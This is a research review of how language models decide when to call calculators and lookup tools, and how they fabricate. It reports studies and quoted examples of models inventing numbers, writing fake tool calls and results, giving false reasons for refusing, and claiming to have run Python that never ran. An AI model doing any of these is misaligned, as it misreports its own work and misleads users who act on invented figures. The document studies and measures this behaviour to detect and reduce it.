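Sun and colleagues then measured how much accuracy is lost for each call saved, dividing the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by the fall in calls per task. If an instruction cuts calls by 0.5 per task and accuracy by 10 points, the result is 20, which means 20 correct answers lost for every 100 calls saved. The table gives averages over the six models, compared with the default. Its last row is a method they designed themselves.

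| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost per 100 saved calls, easy tasks | The same, hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| "Use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| "Use sparingly", reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 | 25.2 | 60.4 |
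| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference. Telling them to use tools sparingly reduced calls but also lowered accuracy considerably, especially on hard tasks.

Sun and colleagues conclude that such prompts suppress calls indiscriminately. But skipping a call on a hard task would lower accuracy more even if the model chose fairly well which calls to skip, because it nearly always fails those tasks without the tool. The number of calls skipped at each difficulty level is better evidence. The instruction to use tools sparingly removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so the models cut back slightly more where they needed the tool less.

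The averages also don't show that the same instruction worked quite well for the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B made 23% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 2 points, while Llama-3.3-70B made 22% fewer calls and gained about 1 point.

#### Reading the need from inside the model

In the same study, Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state contains information about whether it needs the tool. They first ran each model on 900 training tasks without tools and noted which ones it failed. Then they gave it each task again and recorded its internal state just before it wrote the first token of its answer. They trained a probe on these records to score how likely each task is to need the tool.

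On the test tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs the tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With only 90 training tasks, the probes stayed above 0.81.

The paper's title concludes from this that models "already know" when to call tools. A weaker conclusion is safer, because a probe could learn to recognise questions that look difficult, such as those with twelve-digit numbers, without detecting anything about the model's own limits. The probe does separate needed from unneeded calls within each level of difficulty, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But each level mixes 15 environments, so the probe might only have learned which environments the model tends to fail in.

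Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on three of the five environments in each category. These did about as well as the original probes, but the test included the three training environments as well as the two new ones. A probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones led to somewhat lower accuracy at a similar number of calls (82.2%, against 84.8%). They accept that this does not rule out surface cues. When they applied their probe to six sets of search questions without retraining, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80, so some of the signal carries over.

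Whatever the probe measures, it is a better guide to when to call a tool than the model's self-assessment. Sun and colleagues compared it on Qwen3-4B with two other ways of deciding when to call, with all three methods averaging about 0.76 calls per task. The probe led to 90.4% correct answers, compared with 87.1% for asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools and 85.6% for using the probability that its first token would open a tool call.

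#### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues used the probe to control tool calls. If the probe's score for a task is below a threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold makes the software recommend fewer calls.

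With the threshold at 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Calls by default | Calls with Probe&Prefill | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 1,309 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,227 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,155 | −4.0 |
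| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | +5.2 |

The method works well on three of the Qwen models and acceptably on the largest. On Llama-3.1-8B, it works worse than simply asking the model to use tools sparingly.

Llama-3.3-70B improved, but it largely didn't follow the probe's advice. It made between about 2,800 and 3,000 calls at every threshold, and its accuracy hardly changed from one threshold to another. The improvement must therefore come mainly from having a sentence at the start of the reply, whichever of the two it is, and not from the probe. When Sun and colleagues forced the model to follow the probe by starting its reply with either a tool call or an answer, accuracy fell to 56.0% at the same threshold.

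### When a calculator makes answers worse

A tool is necessary if the model fails without it, but calling it may not help. *To Call or Not to Call* distinguishes necessity from utility. A model has a true need for the tool if its unaided answer is wrong, and the tool's true utility is the score with a forced call minus the score without one. For a calculation, where an answer is right or wrong, the utility is 1 if the call corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 if the score stays the same.

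The study tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) on three sets of calculations. The first set is GSM-Hard, the PAL paper's large-number version of GSM8K, which has 1,319 word problems. In one problem, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The second set has 1,000 products of two to seven factors, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13, and the third has 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits.

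On the word problems, forcing a calculator call lowered the score of every model except GPT-5.5. The study also reports the best score each model could reach if it called the calculator exactly when that helped. Readers can calculate from these scores how many answers the forced calls corrected and how many they made wrong.

| Model | Correct without calculator | Correct with forced call | Fixed by the call | Spoiled by the call | Correct when the model chose (share of problems with a call) |
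| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 75% | 4% | 1% | 73% (29%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 64% | 4% | 6% | 65% (31%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% | 57% | 8% | 13% | 61% (63%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 60% | 56% | 6% | 10% | 59% (56%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 59% | 55% | 8% | 12% | 56% (94%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 52% | 28% | 5% | 29% | 51% (5%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 2% (97%) |

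The damage must come from how the models used the calculator. They had to decide on the calculator call before writing the answer, so for a word problem with several steps, the model probably had to put the whole solution into one expression before it had worked through the problem. Without a calculator, it could reason in writing as it went. Letting the model reason first and call the calculator later, perhaps several times, might well have avoided much of the loss.

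The table also shows that true need can overstate how much a calculator helps. GPT-OSS-120B gets 34% of the word problems wrong unaided, but a call fixes only 4%. In most of the remaining cases the model presumably misunderstands the problem, so exact arithmetic won't help. Some reference answers may also be wrong, since putting random large numbers into a story can make it incoherent.

This means the targeting gap can be small even when a model calls the tool perfectly. If GPT-OSS-120B called only on the 4% of problems where a call helps, its gap would be just 4/34, or about 0.12. The gap is a good measure when the tool reliably fixes what the model gets wrong, as in the example with Assistants A and B. On tasks like these word problems, comparing calls with true utility makes more sense.

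For pure multiplication, the calculator almost always helps, at least for models that can use it. With the calculator, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose from 42% to 100% on the products, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 11% to 100% on the squares. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator for every product but got none right, compared with 17% unaided, so its 100% call rate would be misleading if reported alone.

The products also allow an estimate of a real targeting gap. GPT-OSS-120B gets 90% of them right without the tool. When it could choose, it called the tool on 61% and got nearly all of them right, so it must have called it on nearly all of the 10% it would have failed. Out of every 100 products, that leaves about 51 calls for the 90 it could do alone, a rate of about 57%. The gap between the two call rates is therefore around 0.4, assuming the model would have failed the same products in both runs.

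GPT-5.5 squared 81% of the long numbers correctly without a calculator, but when it had the choice, it used the calculator for all of them. Its gap is 0 and its accuracy is 100%. The unnecessary calls do little harm when the calculator is free and never makes a correct answer wrong, but they would be a problem if each call cost money or took time.

#### What the models say they need

The researchers also measured perceived need by asking each model whether it needed help, without telling it which tool it would have. They used three versions of the question, including "Do you need help to answer the question?" and "Do you know the answer to the question?" On questions about facts, the models' replies changed noticeably with the wording, which casts doubt on them as self-assessments.

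Models judged poorly whether they needed a tool, both for calculations and for web search. Their judgments also didn't reliably predict whether they would call it. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched the web after reporting that it needed no help. On the multiplication tasks, several models called the tool for nearly every problem, including ones they could solve without it.

As in When2Tool, a classifier that reads the model's internal state did better than the model's own reply. It predicted true need more accurately for most of the open models on the word problems. Letting the classifier decide when to call cut Gemma3-27B's calls from 94% of problems to 29% and raised its score from 56% to 59%, but Gemma also scores 59% with no calculator. For Mistral, the classifier raised calls from 5% to 43%, and the score fell from 51% to 43%. The classifier may have identified the problems that Mistral gets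 wrong, but Mistral's calls spoil far more answers than they fix.

### Overuse and skipping

The same assistant can call a tool when it doesn't need to and skip it when it does, so the finding that models overuse tools is compatible with reports of models that skip them, such as Phi4-mini. Assistant A makes 20 calls it doesn't need and misses 15 that it does. Whether a study found that it overuses or skips the tool would depend on whether the study measured wasted calls or wrong answers.

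Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Gemma3-27B called the calculator on 94% of the word problems and on all of the multiplications. Mistral got none of the long squares right unaided, so it needed the calculator for all of them, but it called the calculator on only 56%. It failed 69% of the products unaided and called the calculator on 11%. Both models had the same calculator and tasks, but the harness was different.

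The tests probably also encourage calls. When2Tool gives the model a short question together with tools made for that kind of question. In an ordinary conversation, the calculation may be a small part of a long request, and the request may not suggest using a calculator. High call rates in such tests are therefore weak evidence that the same model will call a tool in everyday use.

Even within When2Tool, whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely depends on the task. Llama-3.3-70B made nearly two calls per task on single-step problems, more than it needed. On the 450 problems with three dependent steps, it made only 985 calls, or about 2.2 per problem. When Probe&Prefill steered the model on these three-step problems, its calls rose to 1,789 and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

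## Fabricated values: numbers that nothing produced

An assistant that skips its calculator usually gives the user a number anyway. If the number is wrong, people tend to call it a hallucination. That word covers several failures that have little in common and need different remedies.

A fabricated value is a number stated as fact that no tool call, source or shown calculation produced. Suppose that a bank's assistant has two tools, a calculator and a program that looks up the customer's balance. People might call any of these four replies a hallucination:

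| What the assistant does | Example | Fabricated value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculates in its own text and makes a mistake | It writes out ten yearly balances, gets the third one wrong and ends up 129 too high | No |
| Gives an estimate and labels it as one | "Roughly 18,000, but I haven't calculated it" | No |
| States a value that only a tool could supply, without calling the tool | "Your balance is 6,240.15", with no lookup in the log | Yes |
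| States a value after the tool failed | The lookup returns unreadable characters, and the assistant answers "Your balance is 6,240.15" | Yes |

The first reply is an ordinary mistake that a calculator would have prevented. The second lets users know they are getting an estimate, provided that the label is honest ("about 18,412.36" is too precise for an estimate). Better arithmetic wouldn't fix the third, because the conversation doesn't contain the balance. The fourth is the easiest to overlook because the log contains a call, so a researcher who only counts calls could score it as successful delegation.

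### A correct number without a call

Suppose the assistant answers the investment question with 18,335.71, which is correct to the cent, but doesn't call the calculation tool or show any working. Nothing in the transcript produced the number, so it is a fabricated value under the definition.

A number counts as fabricated, even if it is correct, when nothing in the transcript shows how it was produced. This can seem harsh, because Claude 3.5 Haiku does calculate 36 + 59 internally, so something did literally produce its 95. But a reader of the transcript can't see that calculation, and a wrong answer would look just as plausible. If correct numbers were exempt, a model that guessed a customer's balance and happened to be right would have done nothing wrong.

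The definition is therefore about where a number came from, and whether the number is true is a separate question. A number can also have a perfectly good origin and be worth little. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, describe a set of tools for planning where and how to insert a gene into human DNA. One tool predicts how strongly the inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with real measurements when it received the same kind of data as in training, but only about 0.16 with the data the system normally supplies. An assistant that reports such a prediction hasn't fabricated anything, even though the prediction is nearly useless. (The tool does at least mark these predictions as unvalidated.)

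A practical drawback of the strict reading is that it counts all mental arithmetic as fabrication, even 20 + 20 = 40. When the question contains everything needed for the calculation, it makes more sense to record the number as an unaided answer and mark it right or wrong. Researchers can then count as fabricated only the numbers that the model had no way to calculate. The studies below mostly follow this approach, because they ask for quantities that depend on a simulation, a specialised model or a private database.

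### Inventing a value when a tool is available

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) presents an assistant for engineers who want to connect power plants or large consumers to an electricity grid. One of its eleven tools finds the largest load a connection point can take. The tool simulates the grid with a trial load, checks whether voltages and currents stay within limits, and halves the search range based on the result. It repeats this until the range is narrower than 1 MW, which takes about nine rounds from a starting range of 0 to 500 MW.

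During development, the assistant received a question about the maximum load at one point in a standard test grid. DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the assistant at the time, invented a figure of about 127 MW without calling the tool. That was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW. With the tool's default settings, 3.9 MW would be the highest trial load that passed and 4.9 MW the lowest that failed, so the exact limit could be slightly higher than 3.9 MW.

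This is a single observation and doesn't give a rate. Shamseldein later switched off two safeguards, one that forces the tool call and one that scans answers for unsupported numbers, and asked DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 eight capacity questions each. Both models called the tool every time, and the scan detected no invented values. But the prompt apparently still told the models not to invent numbers, and eight questions are very few. A model that invents one answer in ten would invent none in eight questions 43% of the time.

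*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) reports a rate, though for a less important number. Its assistant, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, helps engineers choose the laser power and speed for 3D printing in steel. The assistant's tools use formulas fitted to 279 simulations to predict the size of the pool of molten metal and the amount of spatter. The assistant called a prediction tool in 324 of the 325 runs that asked for a single prediction.

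The formulas only cover laser powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1,500 mm per second. If an engineer asks for a value outside these ranges, the tool uses the nearest permitted value and reports that it has done so. In 8 of 50 such runs, the assistant also stated a wrong range. In one, it knew from the tool's output that the minimum was 160 watts, and gave the range as 160–240 watts. The tool had returned the adjusted value but not the range, so the assistant made up the upper limit, although another tool would have supplied it.

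Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added the range to the tool's output and repeated the 50 runs, and the assistant stated the correct range every time. An invented range is less dangerous than an invented load limit, but the example shows that an assistant can call the right tool, report the prediction correctly and still make up a number in the next sentence.

### Taking the tools away

In other experiments, the model had no tools. These experiments show what a model writes when nothing can supply the number, but they don't test whether it skips a tool it could have used.

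#### A form with six fields

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues wrote 40 planning tasks for inserting a gene. Each required the same six quantities, such as a safety score for the chosen site and the predicted number of unintended insertions elsewhere in the genome. Most of these quantities are scores that the PEN-STACK tools define, so a model couldn't obtain them without the tools. The 40 tasks gave 240 fields per model in each condition.

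The first condition used an ordinary prompt and no tools, and the second added an explicit instruction not to fabricate. In the third, the models had the tools. The researchers counted a value as fabricated if the model stated it as fact and no tool call had produced it.

| Model | Fabricated, ordinary prompt | Fabricated, with the instruction | Fabricated, with tools | Numbers obtained through tools |
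| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 237 (98.8%) | 0 | 0 | 129 |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 240 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 233 (97.1%) | 5 (2.1%) | 0 | 49 |

The high rates in the first column come from the ordinary prompt, which told the models to fill in all six fields, and Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe the 100% as strict compliance with that instruction. Of the ten fields not counted, eight contained a label for the site instead of its coordinates and two were missing. None of the 720 fields contained a refusal. The result is good evidence that these models tend to fill in a form rather than leave part of it blank, but much weaker evidence about how often they would volunteer such numbers in conversation.

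The instruction almost eliminated the problem, but Mahaboob Ali and colleagues argue that prompting offers no guarantee, because the smallest model still invented five values and a result of 0 out of 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. If anything, that limit is too low, because the six fields of a plan are not independent. Counting whole plans gives 0 out of 40, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 9%.

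But the same uncertainty applies to the condition with tools, which also covered only 40 tasks, so the argument for tools has to rest on how the software works. In PEN-STACK, results are data objects that record which tool produced them, and the usual way a model gets a result doesn't let it create or alter one. This protects the objects, but a model can still type any number into its reply, and only testing can show how often it does.

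For the two larger models, the instruction prevented fabrication as well as the tools did, but the tools also gave the user numbers. In the tested setup, the tools could return only four of the six quantities, which limited each model to 160 values. Nemotron came fairly close to that limit, while Qwen obtained less than a third of it. A model can easily achieve a low fabrication rate by answering very little, so the rate should always be reported with the number of fields the model answered.

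None of the three models was among the most capable available. Haiku belongs to Anthropic's small, fast range, and the Qwen model can run on a laptop. The tools' developers also wrote the tasks, the prompts and the scoring rule. They published the transcripts, so others can score the answers differently, but different tasks could have produced different rates.

#### A prompt that mentions missing tools

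In AgentAM's test without tools, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani put 145 questions to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, five times each. They report that it invented tool calls in 80.4% of the 725 runs. That figure is easy to misunderstand without knowing what the model had been told.

The researchers emptied the list of tools but kept the assistant's usual system prompt, which includes the instruction "Use the provided tools for every quantitative answer; never estimate model outputs yourself." With no tools to call, the model wrote a tool call as ordinary text in most runs.

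In 62.9% of the runs, the language model invented a call but no result, so the user would have received useless code but no invented value. In another 17.5%, or about 127 runs, it also wrote a result for the call and reported the numbers in it. One answer gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a 90% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.54. Only runs in this second group clearly contain fabricated values that an engineer might act on. They also contain a false claim that a program ran, which is a separate problem. A further 8.3% of runs contained no invented call but did contain false statements about the prediction model, some of them numerical, such as a power range of 100–350 watts.

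The 80.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model invents numbers. Worryingly, the model didn't mention in any of the 725 runs that it had no access to the tools.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani accept that the prompt probably encouraged the assistant to imitate tool calls, so they repeated the test with two other prompts. The first only stated the assistant's role. The second also told it to say when a model or tool was unavailable and not to invent outputs for it. The table covers the 505 runs per prompt that asked for predictions or recommendations.

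| Reply | Usual prompt | Role only | Role and instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call written as text | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer presented as the output of a model or database | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Other answer without a hedge or an admission that no model was available | 0.8% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Hedged answer without an admission | 1.6% | 70.9% | 15.6% |
| Admission followed by estimates | 0% | 0% | 69.5% |
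| Admission only | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 4.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

With the role-only prompt, the invented calls disappeared, but about 90% of the replies still gave a prediction, a verdict or a recommendation. The researchers call all of these unsupported. However, most were hedged, and a labelled estimate is not a fabricated value. Excluding the hedged replies lowers the share to 19.5%. Which figure is right depends on how clear the hedges were, since putting "approximately" before a precise number would do little to warn the reader.

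The role-only prompt also never mentioned a prediction model. One of the questions asks what defect to expect at 330 watts and 410 mm per second. Someone who knows the field, or a language model trained on the literature, could reasonably answer that from background knowledge, but a precise spatter volume is harder to defend on that basis.

When the prompt told the model to admit that it had no tools, it did so in about 80% of the runs and gave no unhedged answers. It usually then gave estimates. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani worry that users could mistake these for real predictions. That is possible, but an estimate given after such an admission is about as honest as an estimate can be.

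Hedges were common here but absent from the PEN-STACK answers. The models were different, but the format probably matters more. A form with a safety score field prompts the model for a number, whereas in free text the model can explain that its number is a guess.

### When the tool fails

An assistant can also call the right tool and get nothing usable back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do next in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock. The software forced the model to call the tool and always returned one of eight kinds of unusable output. Calling again produced the same output, so the model had no honest way to obtain the value.

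A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the replies into four classes. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, an honest report says that the value was unreadable. An unfaithful refusal also withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as that the assistant can't access balances. A hedged reply gives a value with a warning. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether the model invented the value or repeated "#Zx!!" as the balance.

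Sethi and colleagues combine fabrications and unfaithful refusals into a "dishonest" rate, which they calculate for 688 of the requests. They leave out the other 336, in which the user asked for something the tool didn't offer, because a refusal that cited the tool's limits could be true and the judging model tended to misclassify it.

Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a neutral prompt, 70 of the 688 replies (10.2%) were dishonest. With a "deployment" prompt, which tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the number was 97 (14.1%), and all but one of these were fabrications. The rates varied greatly with the type of failure:

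| Tool output | Dishonest replies, neutral prompt | Dishonest replies, deployment prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Output cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0% |
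| Timeout | 1.2% | 0% |

The output had the status "error" in the last two rows and "ok" in the other six, even though the value in those six was unusable. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status explains almost all of the variation, because models report a failure honestly when the tool signals it and go wrong when they have to notice it themselves.

The status clearly matters, but the table suggests that whether the output puts something in place of the missing value matters at least as much. Empty and cut-off outputs also had the status "ok", but under the deployment prompt they led to dishonest replies in only 10 of 172 cases, compared with 59 of 172 for redacted and corrupted outputs. Only the redacted and corrupted outputs put something where the value should be, which the model can copy into its answer.

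The published fabrication rates include replies that give the balance as "[REDACTED]", although that text came from the tool and would hardly mislead anyone. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is far more serious. The rates don't separate the two, so the share of replies with a made-up number could be well below 14%.

The requests were lookups, so the results only partly apply to calculators. The calculator in MuSEAgent returns an error message if it rejects an expression, and Gemini reported failures of this type honestly in all 172 cases under the deployment prompt. A script that runs without printing its result is riskier, because the harness may report success and return nothing.

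Sethi and colleagues also tested three other models, but report only how much each one's fabrication rate rose between the neutral and the deployment prompt. The increase was 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model. The prompt therefore affects more than one model, though none of the four is a current frontier model. The labels are another weak point because the model that judged the replies belongs to the same family as the main model. One person checked a sample of 30 replies and agreed with the judging model on 94.4% of the requests that count towards the rates, which, given the sample size, must mean 17 out of 18.

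### Giving the model something else to write

Developers often build assistants with ready-made software frameworks that come with their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues examined nine and found that none told the model what to do if a tool fails. They then tried three changes to their deployment prompt:

| Change | Dishonest replies out of 688 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97 (14.1%) |
| Add an instruction to check the tool's output | 45 (6.5%) |
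| Replace the instruction to rely on the output with one to check it | 31 (4.5%) |
| Add a required status line before the answer | 6 (0.9%) |

The status line reads either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Sethi and colleagues argue that it works because it gives the model a state to report instead of an answer. The other two changes tell the model to check the output but not what to write if the check fails, so it is still instructed to answer and has no approved alternative.

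The explanation fits the other studies. The ordinary PEN-STACK prompt required six values, and the models supplied them. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that its tools were missing only when a prompt told it to.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The instruction for the status line also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, and this list is almost the same as the failures in the test. Redacted and corrupted outputs accounted for 59 of the original 97 dishonest replies, and the instruction mentions both. The researchers chose the instruction on half of the company systems and checked it on the other half, but both halves contained the same eight types of failure. Writing the status first may also help by itself, because the model has to judge the output before answering. Testing the status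 line without the list would have shown how much each part contributes.

The same instruction also reduced dishonest replies with the prompts of three real frameworks, though by less. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. A missing line can also signal a fabrication, since 46% to 49% of the replies without it contained one.

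We don't yet know how often the instruction makes a model reject a correct result. Every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED each time and never gave an answer would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to know the rate of these mistaken rejections before relying on the status line.

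## Fabricated execution: claiming a calculation that was never run

Fabricated execution is a false claim to have run a calculation or program. Some of the invented values in AgentAM's tests came with a false claim that a program had produced them.

A false claim to have run a calculation counts as fabricated execution even if the number is correct. Suppose the assistant answers the investment question with "I ran this in Python and got 18,335.71", but the log contains no tool call. The number is right to the cent, but the claim to have run Python is false, and a user who believes it has less reason to check the number.

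An assistant fabricates execution when it reports a finished run that never happened, for example by writing "I'll run this in Python" and then "Result: 18,335.71" on the next line. If the reply ends after "I'll run this in Python", the assistant has only stated an intention. If it only writes "Your investment will be worth 18,335.71", it hasn't claimed anything about its method, though many users may assume that a calculator was involved. Writing out ten yearly balances doesn't count either, because that is calculation by hand.

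"I ran this in Python" is a more useful claim to count than "I calculated this" because anyone with the log can check it. The vaguer claim is harder to classify, since it may be true of a model that worked out the answer internally. The log must show every run the assistant claims. If an assistant makes one call and then reports that a second program confirmed the result, it has fabricated the second run.

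### Ten confirmed cases in environmental science

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. In one mode, the model wrote a Python function and the test harness ran it afterwards. In the other, the model worked in prose and gave the number itself. The model couldn't get a result from a program before answering in either mode, so any claim that it already had one was false.

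The researchers searched the stored replies of eight model configurations for wording that claimed a machine had run a computation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 replies. Two automated annotators then applied a written criterion, which classed a reply as fabricated if it asserted a completed run as fact and as honest if it hedged, stated an intention, derived the result by hand or only described what the function would return.

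The annotators agreed on 25 of the 26 replies. The researchers counted the other as honest because the question already gave the value and the passage was a plan for a program. That left ten fabricated replies. Two experts in the field read each in full, along with the code the harness had run and its output, and confirmed all ten.

Eight of the ten false claims came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate topics, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. ClimateGPT got no more than 3.1% of the problems right when it had to write code. In two cases, a model made the same false claim about the same problem in two separate runs, so not all of these were one-offs.

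Ten is a lower bound, because a search for particular wording misses claims phrased in other ways, and this one didn't cover the models' reasoning traces. The experts reviewed only the replies that the annotators passed on to them, so they couldn't restore any that the annotators had wrongly cleared. The researchers found no cases in frontier models, but they present the audit as evidence that the behaviour occurs, not as an estimate of how often.

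Scoring only the final answer hides fabricated execution. Ran and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, which has a condition that tells the model to run Python. They found solutions in which the model had run no code but had chosen one of the multiple-choice options and claimed to have calculated it. The benchmark had recorded these as ordinary calculation failures.

They also found a related problem in a much stronger model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. One question, about how emissions spread on an overcast night, requires the Turner coefficients. GPT-5.5 claimed to use them, but its calculation used the Briggs coefficients. A calculation did run, so this isn't fabricated execution, but it misleads the user about where the number came from in much the same way. A researcher who only checks that the log contains a run would miss it.

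### Conversations with an assistant that had no tools

Real conversations can show how people respond to false claims that a calculation was run, which textbook problems can't. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with no tools connected, so it couldn't run code even if it said it had.

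The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, then read 754 candidates themselves. In 450 of these, the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do. In 84, the user asked it to run code or report the output, and in 85 the user treated it as a calculator.

In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the assistant explicitly said it lacked some ability in 35.7% of the 84 code conversations and 25.9% of the 85 calculator conversations. In the others, it didn't always fabricate a run. Sometimes it gave the user a script to run, and sometimes it simply answered, often correctly when the code was short. O'Brien and colleagues give examples of fabrication but didn't count how often it happened.

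A typical fabrication is a block of code followed by a block labelled as its output. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script and an "Output" with two solutions, 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both add up to 389, but neither 6 nor 14 was in the user's list, so a program that searched the list couldn't have returned either solution.

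Most invented output is harder to spot. Another user pasted in a table of data and asked for correlations and their statistical significance. The assistant wrote a suitable script and then listed values as the script's output, but nobody could tell by looking at the values whether they were right.

Some users did question or check the assistant's numbers. In a game similar to chess, a user told the assistant to call a random function to choose the rook's moves, and it replied that the function had returned 3. When the user kept asking how it had made the call, it described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". Another user asked how many parameters a neural network has, and the assistant answered 7,155,072. When the user ran the script that the assistant had supplied, the result was 6,565,536.

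Other users let the results pass. In what looked like homework, the assistant calculated the Earth's effective temperature as 0.6002 kelvin, or about −272.5°C, when the usual answer is about 255 kelvin. The user moved on to the next problem. The assistant did this calculation in its text and didn't claim to have run a program, but if a user didn't question an Earth close to absolute zero, users are unlikely to question a plausible correlation. Some may notice errors without the log showing it, since they can check an answer elsewhere and not mention it.

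When users asked for pictures, the assistant stated a limitation in 62.9% of the conversations. None of the 62 users who asked for a picture did so in another conversation, whereas seven of the 70 who asked it to run code did so in more than one. The researchers identified users by internet address, which is imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from failures they can see, and a text-only assistant can't easily fake a picture. But people whose requests visibly failed may also have stopped using the assistant, and the logs aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

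### A call that the harness never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, reports rates for 13 models and gives a reason to be careful about attributing them to the models. The tools were simulated weather, calendar and medical services, so most of the tasks were lookups and bookings rather than calculations.

The rates come from an experiment in which the software changed one argument in the model's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, before running the call. Each model did 200 runs, except for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3-mini, which did 50 each. The rates are shares of all these runs, whether or not the final answer was wrong.

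A run counted as fabricated if the model received no tool output but its answer asserted a result or action that depended on a tool. This is broader than fabricated execution because it includes invented values with no claim about their origin, such as "It's 31°C in Mumbai", as well as false claims that something ran, such as "I've booked the appointment". The study doesn't separate these cases. For each model, it gives one estimate from a fixed set of rules and another from GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge.

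| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by rules | Fabricated, by judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12% |
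| o3-mini | 88% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |

The rules rarely flagged runs that the judge classified as honest, but they missed about a third of those it classified as fabricated. Gurram therefore treats the rule-based rates as lower bounds. He also calls the judge's rates provisional because no person has labelled these runs yet.

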